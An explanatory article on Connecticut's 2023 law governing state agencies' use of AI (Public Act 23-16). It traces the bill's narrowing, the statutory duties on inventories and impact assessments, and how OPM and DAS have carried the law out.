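# Connecticut's 2023 Law on State Agencies' Use of AI (SB 1103, Public Act 23-16)

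## Why Connecticut passed the law, and how the bill was narrowed

The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence, Automated Decision-Making and Personal Data Privacy* (2023) governs the state government's own use of AI. It began as Senate Bill 1103 and became Public Act 23-16, which Governor Ned Lamont signed on June 7, 2023. The Act requires Connecticut to publish a yearly inventory of the AI systems its agencies use. Since February 1, 2024, agencies have also had to assess an AI system for unlawful discrimination before deploying it. The Act covers the executive branch and the courts. Apart from a clause on data privacy in state contracts, it places no duties on private companies.

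Two offices carry out most of the law's requirements. The Department of Administrative Services (DAS), which handles hiring, purchasing and technology for other agencies, compiles the inventory and must keep assessing systems in use. The Office of Policy and Management (OPM), the governor's budget and policy office, writes the rules that agencies follow.

Much of the debate in 2023 concerned automated decision systems, a broader category than AI. The term covers software that makes, informs or materially supports a decision about people, from a fixed formula that ranks job applicants by points to a machine-learning model that predicts which children are in danger.

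The main worry about such systems was disparate impact, meaning disproportionate harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face. The Connecticut Advisory Committee to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, in *The Civil Rights Implications of Algorithms* (2023), gave the example of CoreLogic's tenant-screening software. The software used arrest records, not race, and did not check for convictions. Because Black and Hispanic people are arrested disproportionately often, it screened out more of them. An arrest record is a "proxy variable" in this case, a piece of data so closely tied to a protected trait that it works much like the trait itself. A tenant cannot detect this from one rejection. Someone has to compare results across groups, which requires information about the system.

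People usually request that information about government systems under Connecticut's Freedom of Information Act (the FOI law), which makes every government record public unless an exemption applies. One exemption covers trade secrets and commercial or financial information that a company gives in confidence. The statute treats information as a trade secret if it has economic value because people who could profit from it do not know it, and if its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. Private vendors write much of the software that agencies run, so agencies can invoke the exemption on the vendors' behalf. Anyone whose request is denied can appeal to the state's Freedom of Information Commission, and whoever loses there can go to court.

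### The Yale records requests

In January 2022 the Media Freedom and Information Access Clinic at Yale Law School published a white paper on what requests under the FOI law reveal about algorithms. According to Inside Investigator, a Connecticut news site, the clinic asked three agencies about algorithms it already knew they used, including what each algorithm did, how the agency had acquired it and how it had been tested. The clinic also used the requests to test how much of this information it could get under existing disclosure law.

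The algorithm at the Department of Children and Families was meant to reduce the number of children who suffer life-threatening episodes. David DesRoches, an associate professor at Quinnipiac University, wrote that Connecticut had signed a no-bid contract in 2016 with two companies, Eckerd Connects and Mindshare Technology, and kept it until the end of 2019. The same companies' software had wrongly flagged 4,100 children in Chicago as almost certain to die or be injured, which overwhelmed caseworkers, and the city had dropped it. The Department of Education's algorithm assigns students to schools in Hartford. The clinic found that the department had spent more than $650,000 to acquire it, CT News Junkie reported. The request to DAS concerned algorithms for hiring state employees and contractors.

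None of the three agencies gave a complete answer, and all three said their algorithms were proprietary. Accounts of DAS's response are inconsistent. Inside Investigator reported both that the clinic received no response from DAS and that DAS withheld most of the documents as trade secrets. Sruthi Venkatachalam, a student in the clinic, wrote in CT Mirror that DAS denied the request on trade secret grounds after the clinic had waited for months. As a member of the clinic, she is the better source, so DAS most likely refused late and provided nothing of substance.

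The clinic judged the agencies' replies "generally deficient across all four metrics." It also concluded that the agencies themselves had little information about how their algorithms worked or whether the tools were effective or biased. The FOI law cannot fix that, because it gives access to existing records and does not require agencies to create new ones. Loosening the trade secret exemption would help when an agency refuses to hand over a bias test, but if the agency never ran one, the state needs to require it. Connecticut later enacted roughly that kind of requirement.

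Three requests about three known algorithms are a small sample. They showed how agencies answered when someone knew what to ask for, but could not show how many other systems the state was running.

### The Hartford school lottery

The Hartford school lottery algorithm was the subject of a separate records dispute that lasted for years. The lottery exists because of *Sheff v. O'Neill*, a suit that parents brought in 1989 over racially divided schools in the Hartford area. The Connecticut Supreme Court ruled for them in 1996, and later settlements produced a voluntary system of magnet schools, technical high schools and places in suburban districts. The state uses a lottery because some of these options have more applicants than places.

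CT News Junkie identified the method as the Gale–Shapley deferred acceptance algorithm, which the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. In its standard form, families rank the schools they want, and every student applies first to their top choice. Each school provisionally holds the applicants with the highest priority, up to its number of seats, and rejects the rest. Rejected students then apply to their next choice, and a school may replace a student it was holding with a new applicant who has higher priority. The rounds continue until no rejected student has any schools left on their list.

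Nothing in that procedure is secret, so the $650,000 presumably paid for software and services built around it. But parents cannot look up how the priorities are set, even though changing them changes who gets in. According to Inside Investigator, the department weighs a student's address, school preferences, socioeconomic factors and whether a sibling already attends the school, and a contractor, Blenderbox, turns its placement rules into code.

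In April 2021 Alicia Solow-Niederman, a legal scholar, asked the Department of Education for documents showing what data the lotteries used and how the department weighted it. She also asked for the source code, validation documents, training materials and any correspondence about the system's benefits and risks. The department released some documents and withheld others as trade secrets, and she appealed to the Freedom of Information Commission. In April 2023, CT News Junkie reported that a case over the algorithm was pending there.

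The Commission eventually rejected the trade secret claim. It found that the department derived no independent economic value from keeping the algorithm confidential, and that students would gain no such value from learning which factors it weighted. This is a sensible reading of the statute, because a school district does not use its lottery weights to compete for customers, and a family that learned them might get their child into a better school but would not make money from it.

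The department appealed, and a Superior Court in New Britain exempted the data on different grounds. The FOI law also protects records of "strategy and negotiations" in pending litigation until the litigation ends. The court held that *Sheff* had not ended, because a 2022 injunction lets the plaintiffs return to court at any time within ten years if they think the state is breaking its terms. By that reasoning, the weights could stay hidden into the 2030s. The trade secret exemption was therefore not the only obstacle to disclosure, since the requester won on that issue and still did not get the data.

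### The case for a bill

The Advisory Committee, a volunteer body that advises the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights on conditions in the state, took up the issue in the fall of 2022. It held four briefings between September and December. At the last one, it approved *Interim Memo Algorithms* (2023), which called for algorithmic impact assessments, a right of appeal to a human decision-maker and changes to the FOI law. When the Commission announced the memo, it urged the legislature to enact a Connecticut AI Bill of Rights modeled on the White House's October 2022 blueprint.

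The full report followed in March 2023 and found that many state agencies already used algorithms, including in hiring, with "little to no statewide oversight" of how they bought, introduced or monitored them. The public often did not know an algorithm was involved, nor did some government employees. The Advisory Committee recommended a public dashboard of the agencies that use automated decision-making, frequent independent audits with published results, a way for people to opt out or appeal to a human, and an FOI law that expressly covers algorithms. It also wanted people from the most affected groups to take part in monitoring.

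The Advisory Committee's report gives many examples of how algorithms can discriminate, but nearly all come from outside Connecticut. Amazon's hiring tool learned from a mostly male workforce to screen out women. In Los Angeles, 95 percent of the child-welfare cases that one system flagged involved no later death or severe injury. The report documents no case of a Connecticut agency's algorithm discriminating against anyone. Its local evidence also overlapped with the Yale study, since Venkatachalam and DesRoches both testified and the committee drew on the clinic's data. The report did establish that nobody could check whether Connecticut's algorithms were discriminating. David McGuire, who chaired the committee, told Inside Investigator it was "unclear" whether the state could even name all the agencies that used automated decision-making.

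Sen. James Maroney, a Milford Democrat, centered his argument on that gap. He co-chaired the legislature's General Law Committee and had led passage of a consumer data privacy law the year before. SB 1103 came out of a working group whose task, CT Mirror (2023) reported, became urgent when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Maroney told the Senate that there were basic questions about whether the state was using AI at all, and that "sunlight disinfects." He also argued that the state should test these systems for bias before using them, because they learn from the world as it is and amplify its prejudices. He told colleagues who wanted to wait that people would call the technology too new to regulate now and too established in a few years.

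Maroney said he did not want to stop agencies from using AI, which probably helped the bill with Republicans. At the April press conference where the Advisory Committee released its report, Rep. David Rutigliano of Trumbull said House Republicans wanted state agencies to follow the data privacy rules that already applied to private companies. In the Senate debate, covered in CT News Junkie's *Senate Passes Proposal to Review AI in State Government* (2023), Sen. Paul Cicarella of North Haven welcomed a bill that would let residents understand the state's technology "in plain English". Sen. Tony Hwang of Fairfield also supported the bill but was less enthusiastic, stressing how hard it is to legislate for such a fast-moving market. The Lamont administration was in favor.

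The ACLU of Connecticut urged passage. The job-search company Indeed asked lawmakers to confine the bill to "final decision" systems, meaning those that act without any human involvement. The legislature did not adopt this limit, which would have defeated most of the bill's purpose. A caseworker who reads a risk score still makes the decision, but the score may determine which family gets a visit. The Advisory Committee described a court ruling that shows the effect of such a distinction. The vendor of sentencing software could keep its method secret from defendants because a judge, not the program, pronounced the sentence.

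The bill also did not change the FOI law. Maroney said any change to the exemptions would have to come from a different legislative committee. Even the broadest versions of his bill would not have made the Hartford lottery's records public.

### The committee bill and Senate Amendment A

SB 1103 went through three main versions in under three months. The original February text would have created an Office of Artificial Intelligence inside DAS. Agencies would have had to notify the office before adopting an automated system, and the office, or a third party it picked, would have reviewed the system for discrimination.

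The General Law Committee replaced this with a somewhat softer committee bill, which it approved 23–0 on March 9. The Advisory Committee adopted its final report a week later, so of the two documents, only the interim memo could have influenced the committee bill at that point. The bill replaced the new office with two AI officers. One, at OPM, would write procedures for agencies but only had to "consider" a long list of safeguards. The other, the AI implementation officer at DAS, would be notified of each new system. The February office had to review every system, but the bill said this officer "may" do so, and an agency could go ahead if 90 days passed without a decision. If the officer found that a system broke the procedures, however, the officer had to order the agency to stop using it immediately.

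Senate Amendment A, adopted on May 11, replaced all of this with the text that became law. The table compares the two versions, using the committee text, the nonpartisan Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 1103* (2023), and the same office's later analysis of the amended bill.

| | Committee bill | After Senate Amendment A |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Automated systems, AI or not, that play a part in "critical decisions" on matters such as schooling, jobs, housing, health care and benefits | Systems that employ AI, for any purpose |
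| Branches covered | Executive, legislative, judicial | Executive, judicial |
| Author of the rules | AI officer at OPM | OPM; the courts write their own |
| Check on a new system | 60 days' notice to the AI implementation officer, who may review it | Impact assessment by the agency itself |
| Power to stop a system | AI implementation officer | No official outside the agency |
| Advisory body | Standing 18-member board, with public hearings on draft rules | Temporary 21-member working group |
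| Inventory | Name, vendor and capabilities, plus data inputs, data sharing, benefits, capabilities beyond the intended use, and whether the system had discriminated | Name, vendor, capabilities and uses, role in decisions, and whether the agency assessed it first |

Mahdavi and Ferguson (2023), in *Connecticut takes a first stab at regulating government use of AI*, called the final version "less ambitious" than the original proposal. They were right about oversight, because the amendment removed every official who could review and reject another agency's system. It also removed the inventory entry that would have mattered most to the Advisory Committee, which would have recorded whether a system had in fact discriminated.

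The amendment also made some duties stricter. The committee bill never used the term "impact assessment", and an agency could have satisfied it by giving notice, following whatever procedures the AI officer chose and waiting 90 days. Under the Act, an agency cannot use AI without an impact assessment. OPM's rules must be "sufficient to ensure" that no system discriminates unlawfully, which is a much firmer standard than a list of things to consider. The inventory became yearly, whereas the committee bill had planned one DAS inventory followed by agencies' own every two years. But the amendment removed the people who would have enforced the duties from outside, so each agency now judges its own software.

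The switch from automated systems to AI brought in AI tools that have nothing to do with critical decisions, but it may also have excluded older decision software of the kind that started the debate. The committee bill would have covered the Hartford lottery, because the lottery automatically decides access to education. It is much less clear whether the lottery's matching procedure, which dates from 1962, counts as "artificial intelligence."

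### What the change saved, and the votes

Cost is the best-documented reason for the rewrite. The Connecticut Office of Fiscal Analysis' *OFA Fiscal Note* (2023) on the committee bill estimated that OPM would need four more staff and DAS five. With consultants, benefits and a $250,000 online portal, the total came to $1,460,800 in the first fiscal year and $2,147,100 a year from the second. In late April, while the $3.6 million two-year cost was in the news, Maroney told reporters that the bill's supporters were looking for ways to reduce it, such as later deadlines. The Appropriations Committee approved the still-expensive bill 45–8 on May 8, and the amendment came three days later.

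The Connecticut Office of Fiscal Analysis then put the cost of the amended bill at a single $100,000, for consultants to help OPM write its policies. Some of the saving came from striking the officers and their staff. The rest came from the analysts' assumption that DAS would spend nothing in the first two years on compiling the inventory and assessing systems, and that the courts would spend nothing either, "due to a lack of systems using artificial intelligence". The Advisory Committee had reported two months earlier that many agencies were already using algorithms. Both statements could be true if few of those algorithms met the Act's definition of AI, but nobody had counted them, and the bill was meant to produce that count. DAS took on a permanent duty to assess other agencies' AI, with no new money expected for it.

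Maroney gave the Senate a broader explanation, saying there had been negotiation "to make sure that we were able to actually implement the bill". CT Mirror reported that the rewrite followed talks with stakeholders, but Maroney did not say who had asked for what. Neither his remarks nor the fiscal notes show that agencies objected to the 60-day notices or to an official with the power to shut their systems down, though that is plausible. In April, he had told reporters that agencies would need impact assessments from January 2025, and new ones after any significant update to a system. The Act moved the start date up to February 2024 and dropped the requirement for new assessments after updates, leaving later checks to DAS.

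The bill changed so late that its own supporters misdescribed it. On the day of the Senate vote, the Connecticut Senate Democrats' *State Senator James Maroney Leads Passage of Bill That Regulates Artificial Intelligence* (2023) announced that SB 1103 would establish an Office of Artificial Intelligence and appoint two AI officers. The bill had not included the office since March, and the amendment the Senate adopted that day removed the officers.

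The Senate passed the amended bill unanimously on May 11, on its consent calendar, a list of measures that no senator wants to vote against. The House agreed to the Senate's text on May 30, according to the legislative tracker Open States, and the bill reached the governor a week later.

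## What the law requires

The 2023 law is codified in three sections of the Connecticut General Statutes. Section 4a-2e requires the Department of Administrative Services to inventory the AI systems that state agencies use and to keep assessing them. Section 4-68jj covers the Office of Policy and Management's rules and the limits on new systems, and section 51-10e covers the courts.

The legislature has since amended section 4a-2e but not section 4-68jj. The change came in the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), which became law on May 27, 2026, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* (2026). It took effect on October 1. Free copies of the code can be out of date. FindLaw's version of section 4a-2e, for example, dates from January 2025.

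### What counts as artificial intelligence

The law's definition of AI has two parts, and a technology needs to meet only one. The first covers "a set of techniques", such as machine learning, for approximating a cognitive task. The second covers any "artificial system" that passes at least one of several tests. The table applies each test to a chatbot that runs on a large language model and to the Gale–Shapley procedure that assigns Hartford school places.

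| Test | Chatbot | Hartford procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Performs tasks in varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight | Yes, if nobody checks its answers first | Arguable: the applications vary, but the steps never do |
| Learns from experience and improves with data | Yes, during training | No |
| Solves tasks that require human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication or physical action | Yes | Arguable |
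| By design, thinks or acts like a human (a neural network, for example) | Yes | No |
| By design, acts rationally (a software agent that pursues goals through reasoning or decision-making, for example) | Probably | Arguable |
| Is a set of techniques for approximating a cognitive task | Yes | Probably not |

The chatbot meets the law's definition of AI in several ways. The definition does not depend on the stakes, so a chatbot that only tells people when an office opens falls under the same provisions as software that scores families for risk.

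The Hartford procedure is harder to classify. Given the same rankings, priorities and tie-breaking numbers, it always returns the same placements. It does not learn from one year to the next, and calculates an exact answer instead of approximating anyone's judgment. On this reading it is ordinary software, as is a formula that ranks job applicants by points or cuts off a benefit at a fixed income. The change from "automated systems" to "artificial intelligence" may therefore have left out simple programs with serious consequences.

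One can reasonably argue, however, that the procedure meets the definition. An official who placed all those children by hand would have to plan and reason, so the procedure arguably solves a task that requires human-like cognition. It also pursues a goal by making decisions, which is close to the description of a rational software agent. The definition's examples are open-ended, and a court that wanted to serve the Act's purpose could read them broadly.

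The narrower reading is probably better, though. If AI included software for every task that takes a clerk some thought, payroll software would count and the definition would exclude almost nothing. The Act also calls for working group members with a background in "artificial intelligence, automated systems, government policy" or a related field, and listing both of the first two would be odd if AI already included automated systems. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research listed the switch among the amendment's changes before the House voted, so representatives could see that the scope had changed.

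In practice, the agency is the first to decide whether its software is AI. If it decides the software is not, it performs no assessment and may never report the software to DAS. The Act sets out no procedure for reviewing that decision. The 2026 amendment kept the definition of AI word for word but required DAS to establish definitions and reporting standards for agencies' submissions, which DAS could use to settle borderline cases.

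### Two bars on new systems

Since February 1, 2024, section 4-68jj has prohibited a state agency from implementing an AI system if the agency has not performed an impact assessment, or if the head of the agency determines that the system will cause unlawful discrimination or disparate impact.

The agency that wants to use an AI system must assess its impact, following procedures set by the Office of Policy and Management (OPM). Route Fifty's *Governor Paves the Way for an 'AI Bill of Rights'* (2023) reported that the Department of Administrative Services (DAS) would provide impact assessments by the end of that year, but DAS's assessments are a separate duty that applies to systems in use.

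A risky system could avoid both bans. If an agency assesses a hiring tool and finds a serious chance that it will disadvantage disabled applicants, the first ban may no longer apply, because the agency has performed an assessment. The second applies only if the agency head determines that the tool "will" discriminate, and the Act leaves that determination to the head's discretion. Mahdavi and Ferguson described the Act as restricting systems "shown to result" in discrimination, but under the enacted text, evidence alone does not trigger the second ban.

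A stricter reading of the first bar would close most of that gap. The agency must perform the assessment "to ensure" that the system will not discriminate, and an assessment that leaves a serious problem unresolved does not ensure this. OPM can settle the question because it writes the assessment procedures and could require agencies to fix the problems they find.

Both prohibitions also depend on the word "unlawful". The Act names 18 characteristics, including race, disability, veteran status and lawful source of income, and the list is open-ended. But it does not make any new kind of disparate impact illegal. Other civil rights laws determine which disparate impacts are unlawful, and some of them allow a policy with unequal effects if there is a good enough reason for it. An agency that finds its system approves fewer applicants from one group therefore still has to work out whether the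 difference is unlawful. The Act does not set a numerical threshold, a test method or a rule about which data to use. The data may be the hardest part. The Connecticut Senate Democrats reported testimony from the state's Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities that training on biased data was among the biggest problems the commission had seen.

### The yearly inventory

DAS must compile the inventory by December 31 each year, starting with 2023, and publish it on the state's open data portal. The Act sets no separate deadline for publication. It covers departments, boards, commissions and institutions of the executive branch, as well as the offices of the governor and other statewide elected officials. For each system, the 2023 text requires at least four facts:

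- the system's name, and its vendor if it has one
- a description of its general capabilities and uses
- whether the agency used it to "independently make, inform or materially support" a conclusion, decision or judgment
- whether it underwent an impact assessment before the agency implemented it

The Connecticut Department of Administrative Services' *AI Inventory* page lists the same four. It also commits the department to updating the inventory as agencies adopt new systems, while the Act requires only a yearly list.

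Knowing a system's name and vendor lets people make a specific records request instead of guessing what to ask for. The third entry is less informative because the answer is "yes" both for software that rejects an application by itself and for a score that an employee consults before deciding.

The required entries also leave out which agency uses the system, how many people it affects and when the agency started using it. Without a start date, a "no" in the fourth entry could mean that the agency broke the law, or only that the system was already running in February 2024. Comparing inventories from different years would help identify cases to ask the agency about, such as a system that is missing from the 2023 list but appears in a later one with a "no".

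The 2026 amendment added three entries to the inventory: the date of the last impact assessment, whether the system has access to personally identifiable information, and its known risks to residents, communities and state employees. DAS must include them starting with the inventory due on December 31, 2026.

The same amendment weakened the original duty by requiring the information only "to the extent practicable based on available data". In the enacted text, that phrase applies to all seven entries, although a bill analysis from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) applied it only to the three new ones. DAS can now omit a system's vendor, or whether anyone assessed the system, if the data are not available.

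### Systems already in use

Both prohibitions apply when an agency "implements" a system, so neither covers a system that was already running on February 1, 2024. The Act's only check on those systems is the Department of Administrative Services' duty to "perform ongoing assessments" to ensure that no AI system in use causes unlawful discrimination or disparate impact. For example, a hiring tool that an agency adopted in 2021 never needs an impact assessment under section 4-68jj.

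The duty also covers newer systems, which need it because the software or its use may change. A vendor may replace the model inside a product, or an agency may start using a tool on a different group of people. The Act does not clearly treat either change as implementing a new system.

But the Act doesn't say how often DAS must conduct its assessments, require it to publish the results, or let it stop an agency from using a system that fails. The prohibition on agency heads also applies only to implementing a system, not to continuing to use one. Other civil rights laws may still require the agency to stop. Otherwise, the effectiveness of the assessments depends on OPM's procedures and DAS's effort. DAS must also assess its own systems, including any it uses to hire state employees.

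### The courts, contractors and the working group

The Judicial Department has almost the same duties but carries them all out itself, whereas the executive branch divides the work among OPM, DAS and the agency. The department publishes its inventory on its website, writes its policies, performs impact assessments and keeps assessing its systems afterwards. The Chief Court Administrator makes the determination that an agency head makes in the executive branch. This respects the courts' independence, but no other office takes part. The 2026 amendment did not add its three new entries to the courts' inventory.

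The clause on state contracts covers any contract with a business, whether or not it involves AI. Since October 1, 2023, a state contracting agency may enter into such a contract only if it requires the business to comply with the applicable parts of Connecticut's consumer data privacy law. That law limits the personal data that companies collect and requires them to keep it secure. Businesses covered by the privacy law already had to obey it, so the main effect of the clause is that a violation may also be a breach of contract. House Republicans had wanted state agencies to be held to the same rules, but the clause does not do this.

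The Act imposes no direct duties on AI vendors, so an agency that wants a vendor's test results or training data has to negotiate for them. An agency can hardly assess a product without the vendor's help. Mahdavi and Ferguson advised vendors to audit their products for discrimination and to be ready to assist with impact assessments.

The working group had 21 members, 10 of whom could vote. Legislative leaders appointed six of the voters: two representatives of industries that develop or use AI, two from those industries' associations, and two academics. The chairs of the General Law Committee chose one voter each. The governor chose two from the Connecticut Academy of Science and Engineering, which advises the state on technical questions. The 11 nonvoting members included the attorney general, the DAS commissioner, the chief data officer and the executive director of the Freedom of Information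 Commission. The two committee chairs and the academy's executive director chaired the group but could not vote either.

Industry had four of the ten votes, and the Act reserved none for civil rights groups or people affected by state algorithms. The Advisory Committee had wanted people from the most affected groups to help monitor these systems.

The group's task was to recommend best practices for state government, comment on OPM's policies, and advise on other AI legislation, including rules for private companies and a possible Connecticut AI bill of rights. Its report was due on February 1, 2024, the same day as OPM's policies, so the group had to give OPM any advice on those policies informally beforehand or wait for a revision.

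### What the text leaves out

The Act imposes no penalties, even on an agency that skips an impact assessment, and it gives people harmed by a system no right to sue. Maroney defended the slimmer bill by saying that the state had to be able to implement it. That is a fair reason to leave out fines, which would mostly move money between state accounts, but a weaker reason to leave out other enforcement, since a court order to stop using an unassessed system would cost little. People can still bring claims under existing civil rights laws, but first they have to suspect that software treated them unfairly.

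The Act does not require agencies to tell people when AI played a part in a decision about them, and it gives them no right to an explanation or a human review. Supporters first wanted to learn which systems the state was using, since it is hard to write a good notice rule for systems that nobody has listed. The ACLU of Connecticut (2023) could also point to a precedent, a 2022 Vermont law that required a state agency to review and inventory algorithms. Starting with an inventory is sensible, but it helps people only if the legislature goes on to add these protections.

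The 2023 text also let agencies keep their impact assessments unpublished. The public could learn from the inventory that an assessment took place, but not what it found. Anyone who wanted the document had to request it under the FOI law, which the Act left unchanged, including its exemption for trade secrets. Maroney said another committee had to handle the FOI law. That does not explain why SB 1103 did not require agencies to post their assessments, since it could have done so without amending that law. In 2026 the legislature added roughly such a requirement in a separate provision. Since October 1, agencies must post, at least 60 days before deploying AI they acquire, an impact assessment for it.

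An agency that follows the 2023 Act should now have an assessment on file for each new AI system. Someone who requests the agency's records may be able to get that assessment, though the agency might withhold parts of it.

The Act does not cover cities and towns, so local police departments and school districts can adopt AI without listing or assessing it. It also does not cover the legislature, though the committee bill had included it. The committee bill had also named the state's public universities and colleges, but the Connecticut Office of Policy and Management's *Responsible AI Framework* (2024) only encourages them, along with local governments and the legislature, to adopt its policy. The supporters' general case for a modest first step is strongest for towns, many of which have few staff who could carry out an assessment. It is weaker for the legislature, which could have listed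 its own software with little effort.

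## How the state has carried out the law

OPM published its rules for agencies on February 1, 2024, the day the ban on unassessed systems took effect. The State of Connecticut's *Policy AI-01 AI Responsible Use Framework* (2024) consists of a general policy and four procedures, numbered AI-01 to AI-04. It covers AI that agencies build or buy, and AI embedded in other software. An agency must first decide whether a proposed system is AI. If it is, the system goes through intake, impact assessment, procurement and implementation.

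### Deciding what is AI

Procedure AI-01 lists eight indicators. Five describe things that AI systems often do: adapt their behavior, recognize patterns, give different outputs for the same input, make predictions and improve with more data. The other three (explainability, context and human involvement) are nearly useless for telling AI from other software. The guidance on explainability, for instance, is that some AI systems are black boxes and others are not.

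The procedure does not say how many indicators make a tool AI. One is not enough, and each additional one makes it more likely that the tool is AI. This differs from the Act, which defines software as AI if it meets any one of several tests. The framework's summary of the statutory definition also lists the Act's alternative tests as four bullet points without the "or" between them, so an agency could think that a system has to meet all four.

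The Hartford school lottery would probably not count as AI under these indicators. Agencies that are unsure whether a system counts can ask the AI Board, the internal group of state officials that advises on AI, but an agency that doesn't realize it has misjudged a system has no reason to ask.

### Intake and the impact assessment

Before developing or buying an AI system, an agency must fill in an online intake form and send it to the Bureau of Information Technology Solutions (BITS), the technology bureau inside DAS. Procedure AI-02 requires the four facts that the Act prescribes for the inventory, and the policy adds questions about security, privacy and copyright. If an update materially changes a system's purpose, the agency must report the system again before redeploying it. This requirement makes up a little for the legislature's decision to drop new assessments after updates, but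 it does not cover a new model that serves the same purpose.

Procedure AI-03 covers the impact assessment. It sets no standard form but recommends 18 prompts as a starting point. They include whether the system will help make decisions that affect residents or employees, whether it will learn from health, financial or demographic data, and whether the agency can switch it off and remove the data. Agencies may also consult outside questionnaires, such as the Canadian government's, which has 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation.

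One of the 18 prompts calls for thorough documentation of how the system learns and how its developers tested it, the kind of knowledge that agencies lacked in the Yale study. But an agency can give a poor answer and still go ahead, since the procedure attaches no consequence to any of the prompts.

The prompt closest to the Act's purpose is that the system "does not appear to disproportionately harm, burden, or disadvantage" any population the agency serves. An agency could agree with this without running any tests. The framework's principles do require agencies to test for bias, and its purchasing checklist calls for examining training data, algorithms and models for it. However, the framework does not specify a method, the groups to compare or how large a difference is acceptable, so agencies decide what testing is enough. They are also asked to disclose what bias testing they did, "if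 any".

Agencies could not examine the training data for much commercial software. Procedure AI-04 calls such products "closed-box", meaning that the agency sees only the inputs and outputs. An agency could still test a closed-box essay scorer by comparing its scores with teachers' scores for students from different groups. The framework could have required at least this kind of test for systems that affect people.

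The agency, the vendor or a third party can carry out the assessment, so a vendor may assess its own product. The framework recommends involving lawyers and program staff but does not name anyone who must sign the result. It also gives the agency head no form for recording a decision about discrimination, even though the Act's second ban depends entirely on that decision.

The framework goes further than the Act on checks after deployment. Agencies must plan a yearly impact assessment for every system they deploy and should report the results to the AI Board, which can request a new assessment at any time. However, the Act makes DAS responsible for ongoing assessments, and the framework has no procedure for DAS's own checks. If DAS relies on the agencies' yearly reports, agencies will be checking the systems they chose themselves.

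The assessment places each system in one of four risk tiers. A low-risk system can be mostly automated, with procedures for human oversight. At medium risk, a team reviews the proposed use and people review high-risk decisions. At high risk, a person keeps authority over every consequential decision. Severe risk means severe or irreversible consequences, and it carries a presumption against deployment without full human control, peer review and the AI Board's approval.

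### Buying AI, and AI that arrives later

Procedure AI-04 is a purchasing checklist. An agency must get approval from BITS, complete the impact assessment, check that the system can explain its outputs, and review the vendor's training and support. It must also verify that the vendor has completed an annual certification "according to PA 23-16". The Act contains no such certification, so it is unclear what a vendor would have to produce.

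Contracts must include a term that the product will not cause unlawful discrimination or disparate impact. They must also require notice when a vendor adds AI to a product the state already uses, and let the agency refuse the new feature until the agency has assessed it and the AI Board has reviewed it. This second requirement is one of the framework's best rules, because much AI now reaches offices through updates to ordinary software. However, OPM can require these terms only in new contracts, because it cannot change existing ones by issuing a policy. The framework acknowledges that free tools and AI features in older systems may bypass intake and procurement, and it relies on agencies to catch them in the implementation phase.

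In that phase, the agency reviews its data sources and documents what the system does, its intended scope and the date it took effect. The published inventory omits that date.

### Who has the final say

According to the State of Connecticut's *AI Board and Governance*, the state set up the AI Board in spring 2024. Its chairs are Mark Raymond, chief information officer at the Department of Administrative Services, and Scott Gaul, chief data officer at the Office of Policy and Management. One subcommittee works on policy, and another reviews proposals that agencies or the board have identified as high-risk.

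The board's role is mainly advisory. It can recommend how much human involvement a system needs, but under the framework the agency decides how to proceed. The board also has a mandate to encourage agencies to use AI where that improves services, which is a reasonable goal but an awkward one for a body that also reviews their use of it.

BITS has more power, because the checklist requires its approval for every AI solution, "regardless of type", before an agency can proceed. Agencies that develop AI without the board's approval risk having the application put on hold. Senate Amendment A had removed every outside official who could stop an agency's system, and OPM's policy partly restored that check. The new check is weaker than the one in the committee bill, because OPM can change its own policy without asking the legislature.

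Raymond described stricter rules in Route Fifty's *This state's 'unsexy' AI policy takes transparency to the next level* (2024). He said the state's policy included model cards, which list a model's age, training data, intended uses and possible biases. He also said the state must immediately stop using a system if it finds bias, while avoiding damage to government operations. Version 1.0 of the framework contains neither rule. BITS may well ask vendors for model cards in practice, and Raymond said none had yet refused to provide the information, but an agency could not learn from the framework that it needed one.

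OPM was supposed to review the framework every year. By 2025 the AI Board had developed its first revisions, on AI meeting assistants and procurement, according to the State of Connecticut's *Better Outcomes through Holistic Approach and Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2025). But OPM does not appear to have published a second version by April 2026, when its *Policies* page still gave February 2, 2024, as the date of the AI policy and listed newer dates for several other technology policies.

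The state's 2025 entry for an award from the National Association of State Chief Information Officers makes the best case for the program. More than 60 employees from different agencies were taking part in the AI Board's work, and over 260 had completed specialized training. Agencies could pilot tools in a protected environment called the AI Enablement Lab. Two high-risk proposals had gone through joint review, which officials believed took less time than separate reviews would have. They argued that it is better to start from principles than to discover problems by experience.

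When asked in the award entry whether the results were better, they answered that this was "actually very difficult to measure." They still planned to automate bias testing as models change and to produce figures for costs and benefits. The program seems to have given agencies somewhere to take questions about AI, which they lacked when the Yale clinic wrote to them in 2022. It is unknown whether the program has prevented any discrimination, and the entry does not name the two high-risk proposals or report what happened to them.

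### The published inventory

DAS began by reviewing the state's software. By October 26, 2023, officials had checked more than 800 of roughly 1,400 applications and found five that used AI, Maroney told the Hartford Business Journal in *Connecticut moving toward state regulation of AI use in private industry*. The 2025 award entry cited over 20 live uses. By May 2026, the state's inventory page had 28 entries. Much of the increase is probably due to the spread of writing assistants and chatbots, but some could come from a change in what agencies report.

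The state has kept roughly to the yearly schedule. A catalogue entry for the State of Connecticut's *Executive Branch Artificial Intelligence System Inventory* (2024) dates from January 5, 2024. The current open data record shows that the inventory appeared on December 24, 2024, and was updated on December 8, 2025.

Old editions are harder to track. The 2025 update went into the same dataset as the 2024 edition. The State of Connecticut's *Publications* page once listed the 2023 inventory, but a later version lists the 2024 inventory in its place. DAS seems to replace each edition instead of building an archive. Anyone who wants to find systems that appeared or disappeared between years has to save copies or request them, which removes much of the benefit of a yearly list.

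About half of the 28 entries are general tools for writing, design, meetings or office work, such as Grammarly, Canva and Microsoft Teams. DAS lists the agency that uses each system, which the Act does not require, but 13 entries give only "Multiple" or "All". The framework excludes low-risk "commodity" features, such as spam filters, although the Act calls for an inventory of all AI systems in use. The exclusion sensibly keeps trivial items off the list, but OPM had no clear authority to narrow the Act.

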